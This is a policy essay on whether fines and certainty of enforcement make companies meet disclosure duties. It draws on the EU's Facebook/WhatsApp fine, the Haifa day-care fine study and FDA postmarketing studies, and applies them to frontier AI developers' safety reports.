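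When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission concluded that matching the accounts had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known this. The Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) called the fine "proportionate and deterrent".

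The Commission sent Facebook its objections on 20 December 2016, according to Agence Europe's *Facebook fined EUR110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp*, and fined the company only five months later, on 18 May 2017. The maximum fine, 1% of turnover, would have been about double, but Facebook got a lower one because it cooperated.

Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook 110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017) explains that until 2004 the Commission could fine a company at most €50,000 for this. Legislators then raised the limit to 1% of a company's global revenue, which for Facebook meant roughly €220 million. The Commission imposed no fines under the new limit for the next 13 years.

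Companies may have become more honest after 2004, but it seems at least as likely that the Commission rarely found out when they misled it. It learned that Facebook's answer was misleading only because WhatsApp publicly changed its terms. A false date in an AI company's Model Report may never come to light that way, so a large maximum fine for misleading the AI Office could go unused for just as long.

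After fining Facebook in 2017, the Commission fined General Electric €52 million in 2019 and the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million in 2021 for supplying faulty information. Both companies had supplied it before the Facebook decision, so their cases can't show whether that fine made anyone more careful.

Facebook also kept WhatsApp. The Commission said from the beginning that it wouldn't reopen its approval, because the approval rested on several other factors. Agence Europe reports that a European consumer organisation regretted this. Facebook had agreed to pay about $19 billion for WhatsApp, so the fine added less than 1% to the price. A developer that pays a small penalty for an early release and keeps the customers it won is in much the same position.

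Companies can also try to avoid a disclosure duty by arguing that it doesn't apply. In July 2026, two life sciences companies agreed to pay $12 million to settle claims that they had failed to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of a deal. This was the largest payment so far for breaking US merger notification rules, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Secures Largest Penalty to Date for HSR Violation* (2026). The FTC alleged that the companies had split the deal into two parts, each small enough to escape the rules. An AI developer could similarly try to avoid a disclosure duty by calling a paid preview an evaluation.

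### A fine that made parents later

A small fine can also make lateness worse. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week experiment in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay whenever a parent was late.

For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four centres had no fine. In the seventeenth week the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table shows the average results for each group of centres.

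| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled where parents had to pay a fine, from roughly one in 20 to one in ten, and stayed high after the fine ended. Most parents still came on time.

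Gneezy and Rustichini argue that the fine gave parents information. Before it, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the day-care centre might have excluded their child. Once it was introduced, they had reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. This would also explain why lateness didn't fall when the fine ended, because parents still expected the centre to be lenient.

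The researchers didn't claim that fines always backfire. They thought a very large fine could plausibly stop lateness altogether. They also noted that late parents were certain to be caught, which is rarely true of companies.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the experiment had happened as described. According to *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, a post on the blog Bet On It, he complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he wasn't allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, responded by repeating the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks. This time they recorded each family separately, and the managers agreed to let Rubinstein call them.

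Lateness rose again in the six centres with the fine and stayed higher after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. This replication partly addresses Rubinstein's criticism, though the same two researchers ran both studies, and the second is a short note with further analysis promised. In later survey experiments fines reduced lateness, but respondents only imagined having a child to collect.

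Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine let them feel they had paid for it. A corporation doesn't feel guilt, although the people who decide when to publish a safety report might. The argument about information carries over better to companies. Before 2026, a developer in California that broke a voluntary promise to publish safety reports didn't know what the consequence would be, and it might have been a much stricter law. Executives can now read in the statute that the penalty for a missing report is at most $1 million.

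The consequences could be worse than that figure, because the Attorney General can also use older laws, as he did against OpenAI. He has good reason to keep that possibility visible.

### Studies that companies mostly finish

The FDA often approves a drug on condition that its manufacturer carries out further studies. RAPS's *Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reports on research in JAMA Network Open which found that these studies were complete for nearly nine in ten of the drugs approved this way, and that the vast majority of the results were public. Since the FDA is seldom known for harsh enforcement, a rate this high suggests that fines are not the only thing that makes companies disclose.

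But a study marked "complete" may still have finished late. KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* analysed FDA data and found hundreds of post-approval studies listed as delayed, some by more than a decade. One of them concerns Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the FDA approved in 2021 despite limited safety data. The manufacturer was supposed to enrol 300 patients in a safety study but had enrolled only 21 by autumn 2025. The FDA has since identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused.

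A government spokesperson told KFF Health News that studies can run late for legitimate reasons and that a delay isn't evidence of a safety problem. The two findings are compatible because KFF Health News included medical devices and studies still under way. Together they suggest that companies usually finish their studies eventually, especially when the regulator also rules on their other products, but can easily miss deadlines that carry no penalty.

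Prompt disclosure matters more for AI models than for drugs, because a model may have a successor within months. A report published three months late could describe a product that few people still use. A drug may stay on the market for decades, so a safety study that is three years late can still help most of its patients.

### Certainty against size

Neither the clinical-trial fine nor the day-care fine worked, but the deterrence formula explains only the clinical-trial result. That fine was large, but sponsors had almost no chance of having to pay it, and none did. The formula predicts that a tiny fine charged to every late parent, like the one at the day-care centres, will reduce lateness a little or at worst leave it unchanged, but lateness there doubled.

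The merger cases also show that raising the maximum penalty doesn't by itself lead to enforcement. If California restored its abandoned $10 million penalty without giving the Attorney General more staff or better ways to detect false reports, it might well get the same result as the EU between 2004 and 2017.

Making enforcement certain is probably a better first step than increasing fines, mainly because it costs little. The FDA needed no new law to write to 2,200 sponsors. A regulator that sends a letter the day after every missed deadline also removes the excuse that nobody noticed, and it learns early which companies forgot and which refused. However, there is still little evidence that letters work on their own. They also can't do much about a company that expects to gain $50 million from being late, so the size of the fine matters too.

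None of these cases separates the effect of a penalty's size from the effect of its certainty. The closest test will be ClinicalTrials.gov after March 2026, because the chance of hearing from the FDA rose sharply while the law and the maximum fine stayed the same. If the share of missing results falls from 30% to 10% within a year or two, that would be good evidence that certainty improves compliance. If it hardly changes, sponsors have probably concluded that the FDA will do no more than send letters.

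### Where frontier AI is different

The most helpful difference for enforcement is that frontier AI involves far fewer companies. The FDA has to follow thousands of trials by sponsors ranging from large drug companies to small university departments. The EU's systemic-risk duties cover perhaps a few dozen providers at most, and the state penalties apply to fewer still. One official could check every frontier release against its safety report on the same afternoon. These companies also resemble the experienced sponsors that did best in the clinical-trial data.

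Regulating a small group also has a disadvantage, because its members are more likely to notice when a deadline isn't enforced. Few other sponsors will ever know if the FDA ignores one late trial, but if the Commission ignores a late Model Report from one leading developer, that developer's rivals may hear about it within weeks from former colleagues, and each will then expect weaker enforcement.

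The day-care fine in Haifa was about 0.18% of an average Israeli's gross monthly salary at the time. For a frontier developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum fine is only about 0.06% of monthly sales. Relative to income, both fines are small, but the comparison doesn't fit a large EU fine, which is set as a percentage of revenue.

Public attention probably helps, but its effect is limited. Hardly anyone outside medicine notices a missing trial report, so DeVito and colleagues built a public website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor. Journalists and watchdogs already follow every major AI release closely, but X also had plenty of attention, and the Commission still found it in breach after two years. Attention seems to work best on companies that care what their critics think, and it doesn't help with documents that only the AI Office sees.

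Frontier AI developers also have less to lose from antagonizing their regulator than drug companies do. A drug company that reports a study late will still need the FDA's approval for its next drug, whereas an AI developer can release its next model without anyone's approval. A regulator that doesn't approve new products has to rely more on fines, and on companies believing that it will impose them.
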